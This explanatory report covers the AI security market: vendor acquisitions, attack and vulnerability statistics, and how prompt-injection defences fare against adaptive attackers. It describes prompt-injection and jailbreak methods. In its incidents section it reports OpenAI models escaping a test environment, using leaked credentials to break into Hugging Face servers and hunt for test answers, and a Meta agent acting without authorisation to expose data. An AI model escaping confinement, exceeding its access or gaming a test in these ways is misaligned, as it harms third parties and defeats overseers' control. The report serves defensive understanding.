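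Zenity has information about what each agent is supposed to do, but it can only block actions where the agent's platform lets it. F5's products sit in the path of the traffic and can block more of it. F5 plans to use that traffic data to train Zenity's detection models, and to use Zenity's record of normal behaviour to decide what to block. This is a sensible technical reason to combine the companies. A partnership might have achieved some of this integration, but it would not have stopped a competitor from buying Zenity.

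F5 is paying mostly for future sales. It expects Zenity to add $20 million to its revenue this fiscal year, which ends in September 2027, and plans to complete the purchase by April. If F5 owns Zenity for half the year, that $20 million is equivalent to about $40 million a year, and the purchase price is about 17 times that annual figure. F5 plans to borrow up to $500 million for the deal.

### Why large companies buy instead of building

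A startup has to win customers one by one, while a large security company can offer a new product to customers it already has. F5 had revenue of $780 million in one quarter of 2025, according to SiliconANGLE, and it now expects about $10 million a quarter from Zenity. If F5 can sell Zenity's product to even a small share of its customers, the product is worth more to F5 than to Zenity's previous investors.

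Customers also have reasons to prefer fewer suppliers. The wholesaler with an agent in its inbox may already pay one company for a firewall and another for email filtering. A separate guardrail supplier would add a contract, a set of alerts and possibly a store of access tokens that thieves could steal, as they did from Salesloft Drift. Forrester tells heads of security that the purchases mean they won't need to "stitch together point solutions", or products that each do one job.

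Building a product comparable to a startup's takes time, and an established firewall company may have few people who know how to attack a language model. Kerravala (2026) argues in *Fortinet’s Virtue AI acquisition rebalances the agentic AI security equation* that agents need repeated testing because their risks change whenever someone updates the model, adds a connector or gives the agent a new task. When Fortinet bought Virtue AI, it acquired both automated testing and protection for agents while they run.

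Ashley (2026) argues in *OpenAI Acquires Promptfoo, Gaining 25% Foothold in Fortune 500 Enterprises* that with each month a buyer waits, a successful startup becomes more expensive, and harder to tie to one platform, because it gains customers who use it with several. The large security companies also feared being the only one without an AI security product, according to Forrester.

Founders have their own reasons to sell. Forrester mentions pressure on customers' security budgets and national rules that a small company can't afford to meet in every country. Series A funding has also become harder to raise, which gives younger startups another reason to sell. The rewards can also be very large. Globes reports that Zenity's founders each own about 10% of the company, and that the venture firm Vertex could make 20 to 30 times its first investment.

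Such rewards attract more founders and investors to AI security, which is good for customers if the products work. But Forrester lists three things acquirers wanted: innovative products, expert staff and early success with large customers. Acquirers, like Series A investors, may therefore reward good sales more than a good defence.

### What customers stand to gain or lose

These acquisitions probably help smaller companies most. The wholesaler is unlikely to compare hundreds of guardrail vendors, but it might switch on a prompt filter that its firewall supplier offers. Many large companies were already the startups' customers. Teams at more than a quarter of the Fortune 500 were using Promptfoo before OpenAI bought it, and most of Zenity's customers are large organisations.

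Customers may have to wait for the benefit. Forrester warns that none of the acquired features will reach customers' existing products on the first day, although small startups with few products should be easier to integrate than larger ones. It advises customers to ask which features are available now and whether the supplier will include them in the current price or sell them separately.

The main danger for a startup's existing customers is that the product becomes part of a platform they don't use. Fiddler's product works with agents built on tools from several companies, including Amazon and Google. CrowdStrike plans to turn it into Falcon Observe, part of its Falcon platform. A Fiddler customer that buys the rest of its security from a CrowdStrike competitor may then have to choose between running two platforms and finding a replacement.

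Zenity's customers are less likely to lose support for particular agents. Zenity's product covers Microsoft Copilot, ChatGPT Enterprise, Gemini, Claude and others, and F5 would gain little by dropping any of them because it mainly sells products that work alongside them. F5 has more reason to reserve the best features for customers who also buy its traffic products.

A startup can also change hands more than once. Zscaler bought SPLX in November 2025, and a year later CrowdStrike agreed to buy Zscaler for $43.9 billion. If CrowdStrike completes its deals, it will own both SPLX and Dreadnode, both of which sell tools that test AI systems with automated attacks. Companies rarely maintain two similar products for long, so customers of one may eventually have to move to the other.

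### Promptfoo and the neutrality of testing

OpenAI's purchase of Promptfoo raised a different concern, because customers use Promptfoo to test OpenAI's models. The tool sends questions and simulated attacks to a model or agent and scores the answers. It can also compare OpenAI's models with those of competitors such as Anthropic. Promptfoo's project page named OpenAI and Anthropic as users.

A company that owns a test of its own models could weaken the test without publishing anything false. It could be slow to add an attack that works on its models, or choose a scoring method that favors the way they answer. There is no evidence that OpenAI has done either. The test's code is public, so outsiders can check which attacks it includes, but would find it much harder to notice one that the developers know about and have left out.

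OpenAI (2026) said in March that it would continue building the open-source project while adding Promptfoo's technology to Frontier, its platform for companies that run agents. It also promised to keep the current licence and support existing customers, according to The Next Web's *The open-source AI red-teaming tool used by Fortune 500 companies*. Promptfoo's founders, Webster and D'Angelo, also promised in *Promptfoo is joining OpenAI* that the tool would continue to work with "a diverse range of providers and models".

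OpenAI appears to have kept these promises so far. In April the project page described Promptfoo as part of OpenAI and still under the MIT licence, which lets anyone copy, change or sell the code. Promptfoo's documentation still includes instructions for testing Anthropic's models, directly or through the cloud services of Microsoft, Amazon and Google.

In June OpenAI announced that it would close Evals, its own product for testing models on its platform, on 30 November. In its schedule of closures, it recommends Promptfoo as the replacement. This gives OpenAI a reason to maintain Promptfoo, since its own customers now depend on it. The switch also makes it easier for those customers to try a competitor's model.

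OpenAI's migration guide (2026) explains how customers can recreate their tests by hand and warns that some scores may not match the old ones. *OpenAI Evals Shutdown* (Gonzales, 2026) points out that missing the deadline creates a security risk, because a company's release process may still approve new software even though the test never ran. Evals customers had almost six months' notice, but a customer of an acquired startup may get more or less, depending on the contract.

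The MIT licence gives Promptfoo's users some protection if OpenAI changes its mind. They could develop the existing code independently, but someone would have to keep adding new attacks. Before the sale, a company of 23 people did that work. Sacra, which researches private companies, describes Promptfoo as an "open-core" business, meaning it sells paid features on top of the free tool. The licence does not cover any promises about those features, and OpenAI could offer its best new tests only in Frontier. Ashley, whose firm works for many technology companies, advises customers who use Promptfoo with several suppliers' models to assess the risk of lock-in now.

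Dreadnode's independence is at risk for a similar reason. CrowdStrike sells Falcon Guardian, which protects companies' agents, and plans to build Dreadnode's tests into it. Falcon Guardian will use the results to recommend improvements, according to *CrowdStrike to acquire cybersecurity startups Fiddler AI, Dreadnode for reported $495M* (Deutscher, 2026). Customers may fix weaknesses faster if one product finds them and suggests fixes, but they will have one fewer outside company to ask whether CrowdStrike's own protection works.

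### Do the products improve after the sale?

There is very little evidence on whether these acquisitions help customers. The best evidence would come from independent testers attacking the same product before the sale and again a year or two later, using new attacks each time. Acquiring companies mostly publish lists of features instead. F5's AI security platform, for example, can run on a customer's own premises or on a network cut off from the internet. That matters to a hospital or bank that can't send its data elsewhere, but it doesn't show how often the guardrails fail.

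F5's forecasts are a small reason for optimism. The company expects its spending on combining Zenity's technology with its own to reduce its profit margins, and it has cut its forecast of adjusted earnings per share for the year by 4.1%. Its promise to invest is somewhat more believable because it has told shareholders what the investment will cost them. But the money may go into connecting the two companies' products rather than catching more attacks.

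F5's purchase of Zenity, little more than a year after it bought CalypsoAI, is harder to interpret. CalypsoAI's guardrails may have disappointed F5, or they may work well on prompts while customers have moved on to agents, which need different protection.

Customers can gather some evidence themselves. Before a supplier is sold, the wholesaler could save a set of test attacks, record how many get through, and repeat the test after each major update. The free version of Promptfoo would be enough for a simple test. If more attacks succeed after the sale, the wholesaler would have good reason to complain or leave, though a steady score on old attacks would not prove that the product can stop new ones.

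## How fast are attacks on AI growing, and how would anyone know?

Attacks on AI systems are almost certainly increasing, but nobody can say how fast. The closest thing to a growth rate comes from an annual survey that the Ponemon Institute conducts and IBM sponsors. In the 2026 edition, more than 20% of organisations reported a breach that targeted their AI models or applications (IBM, 2026), up from 13% the year before (American Banker, *How AI is changing the cost of a data breach*).

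The survey covers only organisations that have already suffered a data breach, so it doesn't show that one company in five has had its AI attacked. The latest edition covered 602 organisations with breaches between March 2025 and February 2026. The percentages are also based on fairly few organisations, about 78 in the earlier edition and at least 120 in the later one. Part of the rise probably reflects wider use of AI, which gives attackers more systems to target.

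The two most common causes of these breaches, at 27% each, were badly configured cloud services and compromised plug-ins, applications or connections between programs. Both are weaknesses in the systems around a model rather than in the model itself.

IBM separately counts breaches in which attackers used AI. These made up one in four malicious breaches, a 56% increase in a year, and most involved deepfake impersonation or AI-enabled malware. A guardrail on the victim's AI agent would not stop a deepfaked phone call. In the same survey, 43% of security incidents involved "shadow AI", or AI tools employees use without approval, more than double the previous share, according to Cybersecurity Dive. An incident can involve shadow AI without an attack on the AI, for example when an employee pastes customer records into a chatbot.

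### Victims who stay silent

The AI Incident Database and the OECD's incident monitor collect public reports of harm involving AI, mainly from the news. They are useful for looking up a case, but they cover much more than security, and entries may rise only because journalists have become more interested.

Some security vendors keep trackers too. PointGuard AI's entry *Meta Support Chatbot Hands Over Instagram Accounts* describes how attackers used an AI support tool to take over Instagram accounts in spring 2026. It cites a SecurityWeek article that relies on Meta's own notices to state authorities, so the three sources amount to only one piece of evidence.

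Meta had to send those notices because US states require companies to report breaches of personal data. Companies usually have no such duty when a hidden instruction leads an agent to approve a false invoice. They may prefer to say nothing, since disclosure can frighten customers and show other attackers what works. Some victims don't know they have been attacked. The attacks on Instagram accounts began on 17 April, but Meta didn't discover them until 31 May, according to Gizmodo's *Meta says thousands of Instagram accounts were breached*.

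Public counts of attacks on AI are too low because some attacks go unreported, while vendors have an incentive to overstate the threat. There is no reason to expect these two errors to cancel out.

### Counting flaws instead of attacks

Software flaws are easier to count than attacks, because researchers and suppliers register them in a public catalogue, Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE). *Fault Lines in the AI Ecosystem*, a study from the security company Trend Micro by Girnus, Ciancaglini and colleagues, searched the catalogue for AI keywords and used a language model to check the results. It found 2,130 AI-related flaws published in 2025, 34.6% more than in 2024, while entries of all kinds grew by 17.9%. Flaws in agent software rose from 74 to 263, and flaws in MCP servers, which connect agents to outside tools, rose from none to 95.

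These totals depend heavily on what counts as AI. More than half of the 6,086 flaws that Girnus and colleagues found since 2018 are in graphics chips and related software, such as Nvidia's drivers. The security company Kaspersky counted 935 flaws in AI and language model services in the second quarter of 2026, ten times as many as in the last quarter of 2025, according to EngineerIT's *The number of vulnerabilities within AI services surged tenfold*. That implies fewer than 100 in the last quarter of 2025, a year in which the Trend Micro study averaged more than 500 a quarter. Fluency Security's *State of AI Vulnerability 2025* (2025) confirmed only 13 AI flaws in the part of 2025 it covered, three of which involved prompt injection. Expel's *The AI CVE exploitation evidence story* tracks more than 1,250 flaws in products from 50 AI suppliers.

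| Compiler | Period | AI flaws | What the count includes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Girnus and colleagues | 2025 | 2,130 | AI software and hardware, including chip drivers |
| Kaspersky, in EngineerIT | April to June 2026 | 935 | AI and language model services |
| Expel | All flaws tracked in 2026 | Over 1,250 | Products from 50 AI suppliers |
| Fluency Security | Part of 2025 | 13 | Flaws it confirmed as AI-related under a narrow definition |

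A rising count can also mean that more people are looking for flaws. The Trend Micro figures jump from 194 flaws in 2020 to 539 in 2021, mostly because Google audited its own machine learning software, TensorFlow. In Kaspersky's count, critical flaws rose almost fivefold while the total rose tenfold, so the critical share roughly halved. This could be because researchers began to register many smaller problems they had previously ignored.

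Empirical Security's *Looking for the AI vulnerability flood* explains that hundreds of organisations can add entries to the catalogue and that they disagree about what deserves one. For example, Linux's developers gained the right to assign entries in February 2024 and then registered thousands of bug fixes, according to Epoch AI (2026), a research group that tracks AI progress. The catalogue also omits flaws that someone has found but not yet made public.

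Prompt injection fits poorly into the CVE catalogue. An entry normally describes a mistake in a particular product, which the supplier can correct in the next version, but language models' tendency to follow instructions in whatever they read is not a mistake of that kind. *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs* (Maugeri, 2025) examined entries from 2021 to 2025 because it was unclear whether the system could adequately capture AI flaws.

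Attackers use only a small share of registered flaws. Expel, which monitors customers' networks for attacks, found evidence of exploitation for 4.2% of the AI flaws it tracks. The real share may be lower, because Expel accepts demonstration code and forecasts of exploitation as evidence. It may also be higher, because Expel may have stopped counting at three flaws per product. Nine of the ten products in its table have exactly three exploited flaws, the same number Expel chose to describe for each.

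The US cybersecurity agency CISA keeps a stricter list, which includes only flaws that attackers are known to have used. On 25 March 2026 it added a flaw in Langflow, a tool for building agents. An entry is good evidence of at least one attack, but it doesn't show how many there were. Other government bodies, such as the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), publish tests of how much models could help an attacker, but these don't measure how many attacks happen.

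### The 97% figure

In August 2025 the trade press was reporting that 97% of organisations with an AI-related security incident lacked proper AI access controls. PYMNTS's *IBM Finds Improper Controls in 97% of AI-Related Data Breaches* took the figure from a CPO Magazine article and quoted IBM's own promotion, which described it as "staggering".

The 97% figure comes from IBM's 2025 survey, which covered 600 organisations. About 78 of them (13%) had an AI-related breach, and about 76 of those said afterwards that their access controls had been inadequate.

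The figure supports only the claim that nearly all of these victims saw a gap in their controls. It doesn't show that the gap caused the breaches, or that an access control product would have prevented them. To show either, IBM would need to compare the victims with similar companies that weren't breached. If 97% of those companies also lacked proper controls, which is quite possible for such a new technology, the figure would be no evidence that lacking them makes an attack more likely. Limiting an agent's access is still a good idea for reasons that don't depend on this figure.

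IBM sells access controls, and its page for the 2026 survey, IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2026* (2026), links to its identity products for agents below the findings. Customers' security teams also benefit from alarming results, and they "quietly use" the survey to justify their budgets, according to SecureWorld's *2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026). News of a threat may even raise planned spending more than an actual breach does. In the main survey, 64% of organisations planned to spend more on security after their breach. When the researchers resurveyed 456 of them in May 2026, 85% planned to spend more after learning what the newest AI models could do.

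Publications can also introduce errors when they repeat a figure. IBM put the average cost of a breach at $4.99 million in 2026, and the average for AI-enabled breaches at $6 million. Security Management's *Threat Actors Embrace AI* (2026) reported $6 million as the average for all breaches and $4.99 million as the previous year's figure. Its readers would conclude that costs had risen by 20%, but IBM reported a rise of 12%.

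Investors' figures can have the same weakness as IBM's 97%. According to Help Net Security, DataTribe says that giving agents only the permissions they need cut incident rates from more than two thirds to below 20%. Companies that restrict their agents probably take other precautions too, so the restrictions may explain only part of the drop.

Vendors don't always exaggerate. Expel argues in its article that the headlines are scarier than the reality. But part of Expel's business is helping customers decide which flaws matter, so it benefits from that message just as a scanner company benefits from a high count.

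### Four incidents

#### Meta's account recovery tool

Meta built an AI support tool for people locked out of their Instagram accounts. In spring 2026, attackers used it to request password resets for other people's accounts, and it sent the reset links to email addresses they controlled. The attackers briefly defaced the Obama White House account with pro-Iranian images, according to Krebs on Security (2026). Meta told the state of Maine that the attack might have affected 20,225 people. That figure is an upper limit because some account owners may have reset their own passwords, according to SecurityWeek's *Meta says 20000 Instagram accounts hacked via AI tool abuse*.

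Whether this was an attack on AI is debatable. Krebs on Security describes a bot that hackers could trick. But Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026) to Nebraska's attorney general states that the AI tool "functioned as intended" and that separate code, because of a bug, failed to check whether the email address belonged to the account. One database might reasonably list the case as an AI attack and another as an ordinary login flaw.

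A guardrail that looks for suspicious wording would probably have missed these requests, since people who are locked out also ask for reset links. Red-teaming before launch might well have found the flaw. A firm limit on the tool's permissions, like the rule that lets the wholesaler's agent write only to the address on file, might well have blocked the attack. Two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password, protected the accounts that used it.

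#### An internal agent at Meta

In March 2026 an AI agent inside Meta acted without human authorisation and exposed sensitive data for about two hours, according to FoxxeLabs' *AI Vulnerabilities Surge as Langflow Exploit Weaponized Within 20 Hours*. FoxxeLabs attributes the leak to the agent rather than to an attacker, so it counts as an AI security incident but not as an attack. Narrower permissions or requiring human approval might have prevented it. Monitoring might have shortened the exposure, though two hours is already short compared with the six weeks that the Instagram attacks lasted.

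#### Malicious code around LiteLLM

LiteLLM is a free program that lets developers use models from more than 100 suppliers through one connection. Expel's list of LiteLLM's three most serious security problems in 2026 includes malicious code that attackers had placed in certain versions of Trivy, a separate program that developers use to scan their software for security flaws. Companies that installed those versions of the scanner let the attackers in.

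A component scanner might have missed the malicious versions in the first hours, before anyone had identified them. Expel recommends locking each package to an exact version and checking its digital signature. Locking the version stops new, possibly malicious releases from installing automatically, but it also delays security updates.

#### OpenAI's models and Hugging Face

In July 2026 several OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to test how well the models could find and exploit software flaws. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models were supposed to have no internet access. They found a way onto the internet, used login details that other people had accidentally published, and searched Hugging Face for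 answers to the test.

This was an attack by AI. The agents broke into Hugging Face, an AI company, through stolen credentials and previously unknown flaws in ordinary software. They didn't have to trick any of its models, so a prompt filter there would not have helped. According to OpenAI (2026), Hugging Face's security team and its own AI agents detected and stopped the intrusion, which supports using AI for security.

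OpenAI could have isolated the tests better, monitored its agents more closely and controlled their credentials more tightly. Some startups sell products for this, although probably few designed them for agents that attack their own test environment. Internal communication was also a problem. An OpenAI team had noticed unauthorised internet access in late May, but the leaders who responded to a related security incident on 5 July didn't understand its significance.

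Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, before anyone at OpenAI had linked it to the company's models. OpenAI made the link on 20 July and announced it the next day. It published a technical report in August, although Forlini (2026) noted in *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* that some details were still missing. Few victims or culprits publish nearly as much, so public knowledge of attacks depends heavily on a few unusually open cases.

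### What sets the attackers' pace

Attackers can hide an instruction in an email without using an advanced model. But companies run their AI on ordinary software, and AI models have become much better at finding and exploiting flaws in that software.

The developer of a closed model can watch for misuse and ban users. Neither is possible once someone downloads an open-weight model and runs it privately, and users can often remove its safeguards. The time open-weight models take to catch up with closed ones is therefore a rough measure of how long defenders have to prepare. In October 2026, the best open-weight model was about as good at cyber tasks as the best closed models had been six to seven months earlier, according to *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months* (Lee and Barry, 2026), an analysis for Epoch AI.

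In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* had estimated a gap of four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. The two organisations use different tests, so the later, slightly longer estimate doesn't mean the gap has grown. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, also found that GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model from June 2026, had cyber skills similar to those of a closed model released in February.

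The results of AISI's hardest tests probably overstate what models could do against a well-defended network. In one test, models attempt a 32-step attack, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, on a simulated company network. The simulated company has no security staff, and the test doesn't penalise models for setting off alarms.

Attacks are also getting cheaper. AISI compared Claude Opus 4.5, a closed model from November 2025, with DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open-weight model released five months later, on tasks that both solved every time. Opus cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek cost $0.28. *AI can turn security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) describes another test, in which an open-weight model turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. The fixes were public but hadn't yet reached users.

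The number of agents to attack is also growing. Forecasts for one kind of access control assume ten agents for every human on company networks, according to Help Net Security, and roughly a quarter of deployed agents can already create other agents and give them live credentials. The ten-to-one ratio is only an assumption, but large platforms can add users very quickly. Meta turned on its recovery tool for every Facebook and Instagram account in March 2026, according to Techlicious, and the attacks began within seven weeks.

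### How long vendors need

Startups usually work on a slower timescale, as some dated examples show.

| Event | Time taken |
|---|---|
| Attackers turn a Langflow flaw into a working attack | Less than 20 hours |
| OpenAI's agents go from finding Hugging Face credentials to controlling several groups of its servers, 10–12 July 2026 | Two days |
| Attackers start abusing Meta's recovery tool after its launch in March 2026 | Between two and seven weeks |
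| Open-weight models catch up with closed ones in cyber skill | Six to seven months |
| F5 completes its purchase of Zenity, announced in December 2026 | About four months, if it keeps to its plan |
| Zenity goes from its founding in 2021 to its Series C | About five years |

MCP shows how a new kind of attack can arrive before the companies that defend against it. Anthropic published the standard in November 2024, and Girnus and colleagues counted 95 flaws in MCP servers the following year. By March 2026 the few startups specialising in MCP security had raised little money. After raising money, a startup still has to build a product, persuade customers to try it and wait while they check its security and sign a contract.

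A startup that raised a seed round in spring 2026 to protect agents will be ready in spring 2027 if it needs a year to build its product and install it at its first customers. If open-weight models trail closed ones by six to seven months, then by early 2027 they would match the cyber skills that closed models had in July 2026. OpenAI also expects that open models will "soon" have abilities comparable to those of the models in the Hugging Face incident.

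Vendors whose products are already in place can respond much faster, since they can send an update to every customer within hours, but they don't always do so. Expel checked whether three large scanner companies, Tenable, Qualys and Rapid7, could detect the most serious flaws in each of ten AI products. All three covered every flaw on Expel's list for Langflow, but for Anthropic's Claude tools they covered only four of the nine combinations of scanner and flaw. The real coverage may be better, because Expel relied partly on what the companies publish, and Qualys rarely makes its identifiers public.

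Defenders have some advantages too. They can use the strongest closed models months before similar open-weight models appear, and OpenAI gave Hugging Face special access to its models after the July intrusion. The six to seven months also matter less for protection that doesn't depend on recognising an attack. If Meta's system had sent reset links only to the address on file, a better model would not have helped the attackers get one sent elsewhere.

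## Do the products stop attackers who adapt?

Current defences stop most known attacks on AI agents, but attackers who can practise against a system still often get through. Anthropic tested both kinds of attack on Claude Fable 5.1, which it released in September, and published the results in the model's safety report, *System Card* (2026). A single attack from a fixed collection had a 0.1% chance of success. An automated attacker that had trained on the test's own coding tasks succeeded in 56.87% of attempts. An extra filter cut that rate to 12.80%.

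### Why prompt injection has no complete fix

Web developers solved a similar problem. In SQL injection, an attacker types a database command into a web form, and the database runs it. Developers learned to send their commands separately from the visitor's text, so that the database never treats the text as a command. These attacks peaked around 2010 and are now rare.

Language models allow no such separation. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), made this argument in its December 2025 article *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. A model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) from all the text so far, whether that text is the wholesaler's instructions or a customer's email.

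Developers can train a model to give its instructions priority, or put markers around an email to show that it is only data. Both methods make attacks harder, but they rely on the model's learned behavior, which a cleverly written email may still override. Filters that search for known phrases are even weaker, because an attacker can reword the same instruction in many ways.

David C compares the model to a "confused deputy", a program that someone with fewer access rights tricks into acting for them. Programmers can usually fix this flaw in ordinary software, but attackers will always be able to confuse a language model. The NCSC article therefore advises companies to reduce the risk, limit the damage, and be wary of any product that claims to "stop" prompt injection. If a company can't accept the remaining risk, it may have to do the job without a language model.

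The leading developers broadly agree that prompt injection is hard to stop completely. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that OpenAI admitted in December 2025 that the problem may never be fully solved. Anthropic had earlier reported a 1% success rate for an adaptive attacker. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* describes that rate as a meaningful risk and not a solved problem. Microsoft combines several partial defences, including firmer instructions, labels on untrusted text and a separate detector.

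Attacks on AI can be manageable even without a complete fix. Phishing has no complete fix either, but companies tolerate it because they can make it rare and limit what a thief gains from one stolen password. So it matters a great deal whether an attack works once in ten tries or once in ten thousand.

### Fixed attacks and attackers who practise

The 0.1% figure comes from a benchmark that the security company Gray Swan built with AISI, CAISI and several AI developers. Gray Swan held public competitions in which people tried to hijack AI agents, then selected 1,804 attacks that worked on several models. The benchmark replays them in 37 scenarios, where a successful attack might leak private data, delete files or send money.

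With 15 attempts per scenario, the attacker's chance of success against Fable 5.1 rose from 0.1% to 1.0%. After 15 attempts, the rate was 9.2% for Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, the best model from another developer, and between 24% and 53% for most others. Gray Swan ran the test, but Anthropic chose to publish the results. Anthropic also left out models that had been targets in the competitions, because attackers had tailored some of the attacks to them.

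A fixed collection of attacks goes out of date as attackers invent new methods. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 5, The Decoder reported a rate of 2.0% after 15 attempts. In the Fable 5.1 report, the rate for the same model is 4.8%. Gray Swan had added 670 attacks and nine scenarios in the meantime, which probably explains most of the increase.

For coding tasks, Anthropic also uses an automated attacker from Gray Swan that improves with practice. Gray Swan trains it on 40 scenarios against older Claude models, then gives it 200 attempts at each scenario against the new models. In 2026, Gray Swan built a stronger version, with longer training and more varied attacks. The table shows the share of attempts that succeeded when the models could reason before answering. The "filter" is a set of checks, which Anthropic calls probes, that inspect outside material before the model acts on it.

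| Model | Older attacker, no filter | Older attacker, with filter | Stronger attacker, no filter | Stronger attacker, with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 2.05% | 56.87% | 12.80% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9.70% | 2.42% | 86.87% | 34.09% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% | 0.39% | 90.93% | 18.21% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 0.09% | 19.47% | 15.76% |

Opus 5 looked safer than Fable 5.1 against the weaker attacker, but much less safe against the stronger one. A company that chose Opus 5 for its 2.68% would have learned very little about how the model would handle a better attacker. The filter's value also varies by model. Against the stronger attacker, it stopped about 80% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded on Opus 5, but only about 19% of those on Sonnet 5.

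The filter helps less against a patient attacker. The stronger attacker broke into Fable 5.1 at least once in 38 of the 40 scenarios without the filter, and in 36 with it.

Anthropic considers this test much harsher than real conditions, because real attackers seldom know exactly how a company has set up its agent, and repeated attempts may expose them. Both points are reasonable, but the first applies less to widely sold products, since an attacker can buy the same agent and practise on it in private. The test may also understate the risk, because Gray Swan trained its attacker on older models, and someone who studied the newest one might do better.

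#### When one safeguard weakens another

Nearly all the failures counted against Fable 5.1 on the coding tasks came from an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. When a request looks dangerous, Fable 5.1's safeguard against helping hackers has Opus 4.8 answer instead. In the test with the stronger attacker, Opus 4.8 handled about 64% of the requests, including every one that led to a successful attack. Fable 5.1 answered 2,826 requests itself, and none led to a successful attack.

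The comparison is not entirely fair, because the requests the safeguard passed on may have been the most dangerous ones. Still, a measure against one kind of misuse seems to have made another kind easier. Anthropic says it is working on how its safeguards interact. A customer who adds a startup's guardrail to an agent could create a similar problem, for example if the guardrail sends suspicious messages to a cheaper model for checking. Testing each part separately would not reveal the problem.

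#### Different tasks, different rates

Results outside coding were much better. When Fable 5.1 operated a computer through its screen, the attacker succeeded in two of 2,800 attempts. In a web browser, 29 of about 1,100 attempts succeeded without Anthropic's extra safeguards, and none succeeded with them.

No attack succeeded in the browser test's 110 scenarios. If those scenarios were a random sample of real situations, this result would still be consistent with attackers succeeding in up to about 2.7% of real situations, at the 95% confidence level. The test also reused attacks that testers had first developed against Claude Opus 4.7.

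Even so, Anthropic has made progress on browser agents. VentureBeat's *Anthropic’s browser agent got hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged* reports that, without safeguards, Opus 4.8, released in May 2026, was hijacked 31.5% of the time, down from 50.7% for the earlier Sonnet 4.6. Safeguards cut the Opus 4.8 rate to 0.5%.

Comparing developers is harder because they report different tests and measures. OpenAI's April 2026 report on GPT-5.5 covered prompt injection in a single section, on known attacks against connectors to other services, according to VentureBeat. OpenAI gave a robustness score, where higher is better, rather than an attack success rate. A developer that publishes bad results for its own model may therefore look worse than one that never ran the test.

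Fable 5.1 is also no longer Anthropic's newest model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released three weeks later, reports that the model did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every prompt injection test. But it was more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions. In November, Mowshowitz (2026) reviewed the report on Fable 5.1's successor in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*.

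AISI has found a similar mix of progress and failure with jailbreaks. It reported in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 that its experts had got past the safeguards of every system they had tested. Finding a general method for getting help with biological misuse took them about ten minutes on one model, but more than seven hours on another released six months later. A delay of several hours will put off many casual attackers, though not a determined group.

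#### What this implies for guardrails from startups

None of these rates measures a startup's guardrail. Anthropic's filter does a similar job, so the drop from 57% to 13% is a rough guide to what a good guardrail might add. A startup's guardrail could do worse because it has to work with models from several developers, or better for a while if attackers have had less practice against it.

*The attacker moves second* (Nasr et al., 2025) found that adaptive attackers could get past most of the published defences it tested, including many with reported attack success rates near zero. This is a reason for caution about commercial guardrails. A fair comparison of these products would need to give each one the same agent and tasks, and give the attacker time to practise against it. It would also need to measure how much legitimate work each product blocks, since a filter could stop every email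 attack by rejecting all email.

### A thousand attempts at the same filter

Suppose a filter stops 99% of attacks, and each attempt has the same chance of success whatever happened before. The chance that it stops 1,000 attempts in a row is 0.99^1000, or about 0.004%, so the attacker has a more than 99.99% chance of getting through at least once. If the filter stops 99.9% of attacks, that chance is still about 63%.

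Real attempts are not independent. A filter that misses one wording will probably miss it again, and sending 1,000 copies of a wording it catches won't help the attacker. Attackers also learn from failures, so their later attempts may be better than their first. Defenders can learn too, and may block a sender after the third suspicious email.

A single strong attack on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. The attacker's chance of success rose to 33.6% after ten attempts and 63% after 100. If the attempts were independent, it would have been 38% and 99%.

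Results for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 were even further from the simple formula, which assumes that attempts are independent. When the model operated a computer through its screen, a single attack attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the chance of at least one success reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt, according to VentureBeat. Under the formula, it would have passed 78.6% by the eighth attempt. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts against the same model failed.

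The most likely explanation is that the averages combine very different tasks. The attacker succeeds almost immediately on some and never succeeds on others. The wholesaler would therefore learn more from testing its own agent on its own work than from an average success rate. If the agent's task is easy to attack, the attacker may need only a few emails.

Attackers can also spread their attempts over many victims. Anthropic points out that the same email can go to a thousand inboxes and hijack every agent that follows its instructions. If the victims use the same model and guardrail, their results won't be independent either. A 1% success rate might then mean that most attack emails fail everywhere, while one in a hundred works nearly everywhere. A popular guardrail can reduce that danger if its vendor spots the successful email at the first few victims and sends all its customers an update.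 If the vendor is slow, the email can hijack agents at more companies because so many of them share the guardrail.

### Ten attacks in a million messages

A guardrail can also fail by raising too many false alarms. Suppose the wholesaler and its partners receive a million messages, ten of which contain an attack, and the guardrail detects 99% of attacks but also flags 1% of harmless messages. It will catch about ten attacks and flag about 10,000 harmless messages, so only about one alarm in a thousand will be real.

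If an employee needs two minutes to check each alarm, checking them all takes about 330 hours. Few companies would do that for long. They might let the guardrail delete flagged messages automatically, which would lose thousands of real orders and complaints, or make it less sensitive, which would let more attacks through. Cutting the false alarm rate to 0.1% would help a great deal, but 99 out of 100 alarms would still be false.

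A better solution is to check only the agent's risky actions, such as changing payment details or sending a file, since reading an email is usually harmless. Suppose only 1,000 of the million messages, including all ten attacks, lead the agent to attempt something risky. Checking just those 1,000 actions, with the same error rates, would raise about ten false alarms and catch about ten attacks. About half the alarms would be real, and an employee could review them all in under an hour.

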